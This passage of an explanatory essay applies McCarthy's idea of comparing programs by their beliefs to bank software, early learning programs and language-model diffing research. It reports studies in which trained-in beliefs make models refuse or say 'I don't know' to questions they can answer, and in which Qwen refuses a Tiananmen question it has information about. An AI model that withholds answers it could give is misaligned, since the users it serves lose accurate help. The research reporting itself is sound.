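According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the researchers then guessed that the training data contained English prompts paired with replies in other languages, and they found such pairs. Somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. A model trained on these examples could learn to look for signs that an English speaker was really a Russian speaker, because the right reply in those examples was in Russian.

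A technician can ask where a program that somebody designed stores the false belief, because the designer probably chose a place for it. For Opus 4.6, it was more useful to ask what had taught the model the belief. The faulty pairs all had the same kind of error, which could affect replies in several languages. An engineer could correct them and retrain the model without knowing which weights were responsible, then use new prompts to check that the belief was gone.

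The descriptions can be wrong, so they are better for suggesting a false belief than for proving one. When a text is about a dynasty, for example, they may name one of its kings whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore looked for themes that recurred across several descriptions and checked their conclusions by other means. They also tested the tool by giving it to AI agents that had to find out why a model misbehaved. Other researchers had trained the model to do so. The agents did better with the tool than without it, but The Decoder reports that they identified the cause in only 12% of attempts.

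## Comparing programs by what they believe

McCarthy's sixth reason, a late addition to his list, is that the best way to describe how a program differs from another, actual or hypothetical, may be to say how their beliefs differ. For example, someone looking for a fault can often compare the faulty program with an earlier version that worked, or with the program the designer meant to write.

### Same beliefs, different code

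Programmers usually compare two programs with a tool that lists the lines that differ. Suppose bank A uses this program to decide when a customer can spend a cheque:

```
clearing_days = 3
when a customer pays in a cheque for x dollars:
    add (x, today + clearing_days) to entries
when a customer asks for y dollars:
    total = sum of the entries dated today or earlier
    if y is at most total:
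        pay out y and add (-y, today) to entries
```

Bank B uses this one:

```
when a customer pays in a cheque for x dollars:
    waiting[3] = waiting[3] + x
every midnight:
    balance = balance + waiting[1]
    waiting[1] = waiting[2]
    waiting[2] = waiting[3]
    waiting[3] = 0
when a customer asks for y dollars:
    if y is at most balance:
        pay out y and subtract y from balance
```

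Bank C uses bank A's program, except that its first line is `clearing_days = 0`. A customer with 40 dollars pays in a cheque for 100 dollars on Monday and asks to withdraw 60 dollars on Tuesday. Banks A and B refuse her until Thursday, but bank C pays her on Tuesday.

| Programs | Lines that differ | Difference in belief |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | All but two | None |
| A and C | One | A thinks a cheque is money after three days, C thinks so at once |
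| B and C | All but two | B thinks a cheque is money after three days, C thinks so at once |

The tool reports that almost everything differs between A and B, and a programmer has to follow a cheque through three midnights to see that the two programs agree. When it compares A and C, it finds the important line immediately and states the change more exactly than a sentence about beliefs could. But it doesn't show how much the change matters, because a new width for printed receipts would look just as small.

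Talk of beliefs helps most in comparing B and C, where only one difference affects customers and the rest are differences in method. But it also hides differences in the code that someone who has to keep the programs running needs to know about. For example, if bank B's computer is off at midnight, its program will go on believing that Monday's cheque is not yet money, while bank A's won't.

### If it had believed otherwise

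Bank A's program would have paid on Tuesday if it had believed that the account held 140 dollars. This statement compares the program with a hypothetical one without specifying how the hypothetical program's memory would be arranged. McCarthy needed only an approximate theory in which one component can change while the others stay fixed. When his law u = f(x, y, z) is applied to the bank, x is the believed balance, y is the request, z is the goal of never overdrawing an account, and u is the response. Changing only x, from 40 to 140, changes u from a refusal to a payment.

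McCarthy defined free action in the same way. Suppose a program does X because it believes "I should do X now". The action is free if the program would not have done X had it believed "I shouldn't do X now" instead. The theory has to define what changing this one belief means, but it doesn't have to describe the rest of the world in which the belief was different.

Some beliefs can't change one at a time. A simple thermostat believes that the room is too cold, OK or too hot, and always holds exactly one of these beliefs. If it hadn't believed the room was OK, we can't say whether it would have turned the furnace on or off, because we don't know which of the other two beliefs it would have held. McCarthy's alternative description gives the thermostat one belief about the actual temperature and another about the right temperature. Either can change alone, which avoids the problem and is a good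 reason to prefer this description for comparing thermostats.

Beliefs that follow from other beliefs raise a similar difficulty. Bank A's program believes that the balance is 40 dollars, that the request is for 60, and that the request is too large. If we changed only the last belief, the three would contradict one another, so we have to vary the first two and let the third follow. This is easy in a small program but hard in one that draws many conclusions, because we have to know which beliefs depend on which. The experiments on model editing showed that engineers can change a language model's answer to one question while its related answers stay the same. But the edited model is a poor example of a program that differs in one belief, since a believer would have changed the related answers too.

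### More knowledge or more speed

McCarthy compared programs this way when he discussed the chess computers of the 1970s. He thought Dennett had credited them with too much. Their beliefs were almost all about particular positions. They believed almost no general propositions about chess, and McCarthy thought this explained many of their weaknesses. No program could represent the fact that Black had a backward pawn, one that other pawns can't protect, and that White might cramp Black's position by putting pressure on it. To do so, a program would need rules for deriving such statements and would have to use them in choosing which moves to examine.

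He similarly distinguished using a law of logic from believing it. Many programs could infer q from p and "if p then q", but couldn't reason about their own ability to make such inferences.

Designers learned from these comparisons what their programs lacked. They couldn't have learned this by comparing code line by line, because the better programs hadn't been written yet. Adding the missing beliefs wasn't necessarily the only way to improve a program, however. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, relied heavily on speed and could examine about 200 million positions a second.

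Dietterich (1986), in *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, distinguished programs that gain knowledge from programs that only get faster. He compared learning programs before and after learning, using Newell's assumption that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows.

LEX, a program for solving integrals in calculus, started with all the standard methods and could have solved any solvable problem with enough time and memory. With practice it learned which methods to try first. Dietterich concluded that its knowledge had not changed, and called this kind of improvement symbol level learning. MRS, a program that stored facts, did gain knowledge. After its user told it that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, it could infer that Socrates was mortal, but not whether Homer was. Once the user added that Homer is a man, it could infer that Homer was mortal too.

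By Dietterich's definition, a program has gained knowledge if it can answer every question it could answer before and at least one more. Its earlier answers may change, so it can correct mistakes, but forgetting doesn't count as learning. Neither does merely replacing one belief with another. If bank A changed `clearing_days` to 0, its program would believe something different without having learned anything.

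A third program, AQ11, derived general rules from examples. Suppose it is told that a small red square and a big black circle are pretty, and that a small black circle is not. It could conclude that everything big or red is pretty, or that everything big or square is. Both rules fit the examples and are equally simple, but only the first implies that a small red circle is pretty. Two versions of AQ11 that differed only in how they broke the tie would have different beliefs.

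Neither rule follows from the examples, so we can't predict AQ11's choice from what it knows. We could credit it with some earlier knowledge that favours one rule, but we would have to do this again for every subject. Researchers used AQ11 to work out rules for diagnosing 15 soybean diseases from 290 examples, and Dietterich thought it absurd to say the program had started with knowledge of soybeans.

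His approach implies that a novice who has just learned the rules of chess knows as much as a grand master, because the best move in every position follows from the rules. Dietterich found this "very unsatisfying" and treated the grand master as two parts. One part knows the rules and could in principle search through every game. The other is a store of patterns for recognising good and bad positions, which gains knowledge through years of study. Whether a player or program has learned something can thus depend on whether we consider the whole or only one part of it.

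McCarthy's conditions don't need this division, because they only require a program to believe the obvious consequences of its beliefs. A grand master believes that many chess positions are lost when a novice has no opinion about them. But more consequences are obvious to a faster program, so on McCarthy's approach, making a program faster will sometimes also give it new beliefs.

### Comparing language models

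A line-by-line comparison of a language model before and after further training would list possibly billions of numbers, each slightly changed. Researchers therefore compare the models' activations or answers, a method they call model diffing. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) liken it to the tools programmers use to review code changes.

Researchers compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which have different internal structures. From 100 million pairs of activations, they built a dictionary of internal features in three parts: those shared by both models, those found only in Llama, and those found only in Qwen. They then turned individual features up or down to see what changed. One of Qwen's features controlled how closely the model followed the Chinese Communist Party's account of events, and one of Llama's controlled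 assertions of American superiority.

Most of the features found in only one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only for a first screening. When they repeated the process with different settings and random starting points, they found the broad Chinese feature every time, the American one in four runs out of five, and narrower Chinese ones in two or three. Observers using this method separately would probably agree about the largest differences, but each would miss some smaller ones that the others found. Jiralerspong and Bricken also warn that a feature found only in Qwen does not mean that Llama lacks the concept, since Llama may represent it differently.

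Comparing activations can also reveal what a model's training was about without revealing what the model now believes. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes models whose training had shifted their activations even on the first few tokens of unrelated web pages. One was a small model trained on false facts about baking. An AI agent studied the shift and concluded that the training was about technical cooking, an answer graded 3 out of 5. The traces mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed unrelated text into the training, so ordinary training may leave much less to find.

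Comparing answers may work as well. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe how two models' outputs differed. This did about as well as a method based on internal features, and it usually picked out more abstract differences. Comparing outputs can miss changes too slight to affect the text. *Diff Mining* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing the probabilities each model assigns to every possible next token.

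### One model trained on six beliefs

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single belief could account for many differences between versions of a model. They started from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy, that a person's core belief about themselves shapes how they react to, explain and remember events, and whether they try.

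The training texts were brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, each written as if by someone who believed they were worthless, unlovable, incapable, worthy, lovable or capable. The events were the same for all six beliefs, and at most 1.2% of the reactions contained words that named the belief. Wu and colleagues used ten open models with 1.7 to 70 billion weights. For each model, they trained six small sets of additional weights, one per belief, and left the original weights unchanged, so the six versions of a model differed only in the added weights.

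Wu and colleagues tested the versions on a questionnaire written by clinicians, with 96 situations and six possible replies to each, one for each belief. Nine clinical raters who didn't know the intended answers matched 79.5% of the replies to the right belief, when guessing would have matched 16.7%. For each situation, Wu and colleagues recorded which reply a model made most probable, after allowing for length. The main results concern five kinds of question that were not in the training, including how one copes with a problem, what one remembers and how one explains an event.

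A model with no preference would choose the trained belief 16.7% of the time. After training, the ten models chose it between 31% and 41% of the time. Wu and colleagues tested several simpler explanations:

| Simpler explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any further training would do this | Train three of the models on neutral reactions to the same events | In every comparison, the version trained on a belief chose it more often than the neutral version |
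| The model repeats phrases from its training | Look at the third of questions where the expected reply had the least advantage in resembling the training text | Choices still shifted by 15 percentage points |
| The model became more negative or more positive in general | Predict the changes in a new model from tone alone, then add the trained belief | The share of variation explained rose from 30% to 40% |

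The only exception was models trained on reactions from someone who felt unlovable, which moved further towards "worthless" than towards "unlovable". The clinical raters had also confused these two more than any other pair of negative beliefs.

The training also changed how the models behaved on unrelated tasks. When asked factual questions they could answer correctly, models trained on the belief that they were incapable said "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief. Wu and colleagues predicted this before testing it.

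This is the best evidence for McCarthy's sixth reason. Someone who hears that one version believes it is incapable could guess that it will decline questions it could have answered. Nobody would guess that from a list of weights, and it would be hard to guess from remarks about late buses. But "believes it is incapable" may describe the difference too narrowly. The models' judgements about other people shifted by about as much as their judgements about themselves, even for a man called Jordan who never appeared in the training. A person who thinks she is incapable doesn't usually conclude that other people are too. It may be more accurate to say that these versions expect people in general to be incapable, themselves included.

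### Which thing holds the belief

Wu and colleagues compared sets of weights, but the same model can also hold different beliefs in different conversations. In McCarthy's terms, the weights are part of the program and the activations are part of its state. A claim that two models believe different things therefore needs to specify whether it is about the weights, a particular conversation or a character the model adopts.

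The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), argues that we talk to "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs", and that these agents belong to threads of conversation. According to Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, Chalmers rejects the model itself as the believer partly because it behaves so differently in different contexts, and rejects the hardware because different data centres may handle successive parts of one conversation. A thread continues across data centres, and even if the company switches the conversation to a different model halfway through.

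Beckmann and Butlin think switching models partway through a response replaces one mind with another. When Claude had to find a rhyme for "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude started the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". If another model took over after "His hunger", it would receive those two words but not the plan to end with "rabbit", and might end with "habit".

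They also take seriously the idea that beliefs belong to personas, stable characters such as the helpful assistant. They ran a small experiment on a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had drifted into presenting itself as a conscious being. They kept the text but shifted the stored activations from the model's earlier replies by about 15% towards the assistant persona. They then asked ten times who it was. The original always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the altered version always called itself a language model. The weights and the transcript were the same in both cases, so they could not explain the difference.

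Beckmann and Butlin leave open which of three things holds the beliefs: the model as it runs in one conversation, the part of a conversation in which it keeps one persona, or a persona across all its conversations. The third option has the odd consequence that one mind can hold contradictory beliefs if two users tell it incompatible things.

When we compare programs, we can attribute a belief to whichever candidate, such as the weights or a single conversation, keeps the difference between the programs stable. The beliefs that Wu and colleagues trained into models persisted when the models took on another role, so it makes sense to attribute them to the weights. If a user tells a model some news, the new belief belongs to that conversation. Smolin and Wilder branched a model's reasoning and found that its degree of belief varies with that reasoning, so one conversation with each of two models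 is too few to show that the models differ.

### Belief, goal or skill

Bank C's program pays on Tuesday. It may think the cheque is money, or it may "know" that the cheque hasn't cleared and have the goal of lending good customers what they need. It differs from bank A's program in belief if it prints a balance of 140 dollars and charges nothing, and in goals if it prints 40 dollars and charges interest on the other 20.

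McCarthy's method of changing one component at a time suggests how to tell differences in belief, goals and skill apart. Two programs probably differed in belief if they behave alike once they have the same information, and in goals if they behave alike once they have the same instructions or rewards. If one program only needs more time or a hint about method to match the other, it lacked skill. The versions of LEX before and after practice differed in skill, since the earlier one only needed more time. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) similarly argues that training a language model to reason at length mainly teaches it when to use methods it already had.

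Two of Jiralerspong and Bricken's results show why the test is needed. Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but answered more truthfully when they turned down the feature for following the party's account. It evidently had the information, so its refusal was not due to ignorance or a false belief. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B refused to reproduce copyrighted texts. When they turned down the feature behind those refusals, it mostly made the texts up. It had a rule against reproducing them and also didn't know them well enough to do so.

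Sometimes belief and skill are hard to separate. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. In every version, probes could be used to distinguish true statements from false ones almost perfectly, with or without a "not" in them. Yet several earlier versions didn't use this information in their answers, and the further training corrected this. We could say that these earlier versions had false beliefs about negated statements, based on their answers, or that they knew the truth but lacked the skill to report it, based on the probes. Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use favours the first description, because it requires a belief to guide what the model does. Saying that the model has the information but doesn't use it is more helpful to an engineer, who then knows that she needn't supply more facts.

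The models that said "I don't know" too often had the skill to answer. They may have believed they were incapable, or they may have had a stronger wish to avoid mistakes. The two explanations account for the refusals about equally well, but the belief explains the whole pattern better because it also accounts for how these models explained events and what they remembered. An experimenter could help to separate the explanations by removing any penalty for a wrong answer. A model that only wanted to avoid penalties should then start answering, while one that believed it was incapable might still see no point in trying.
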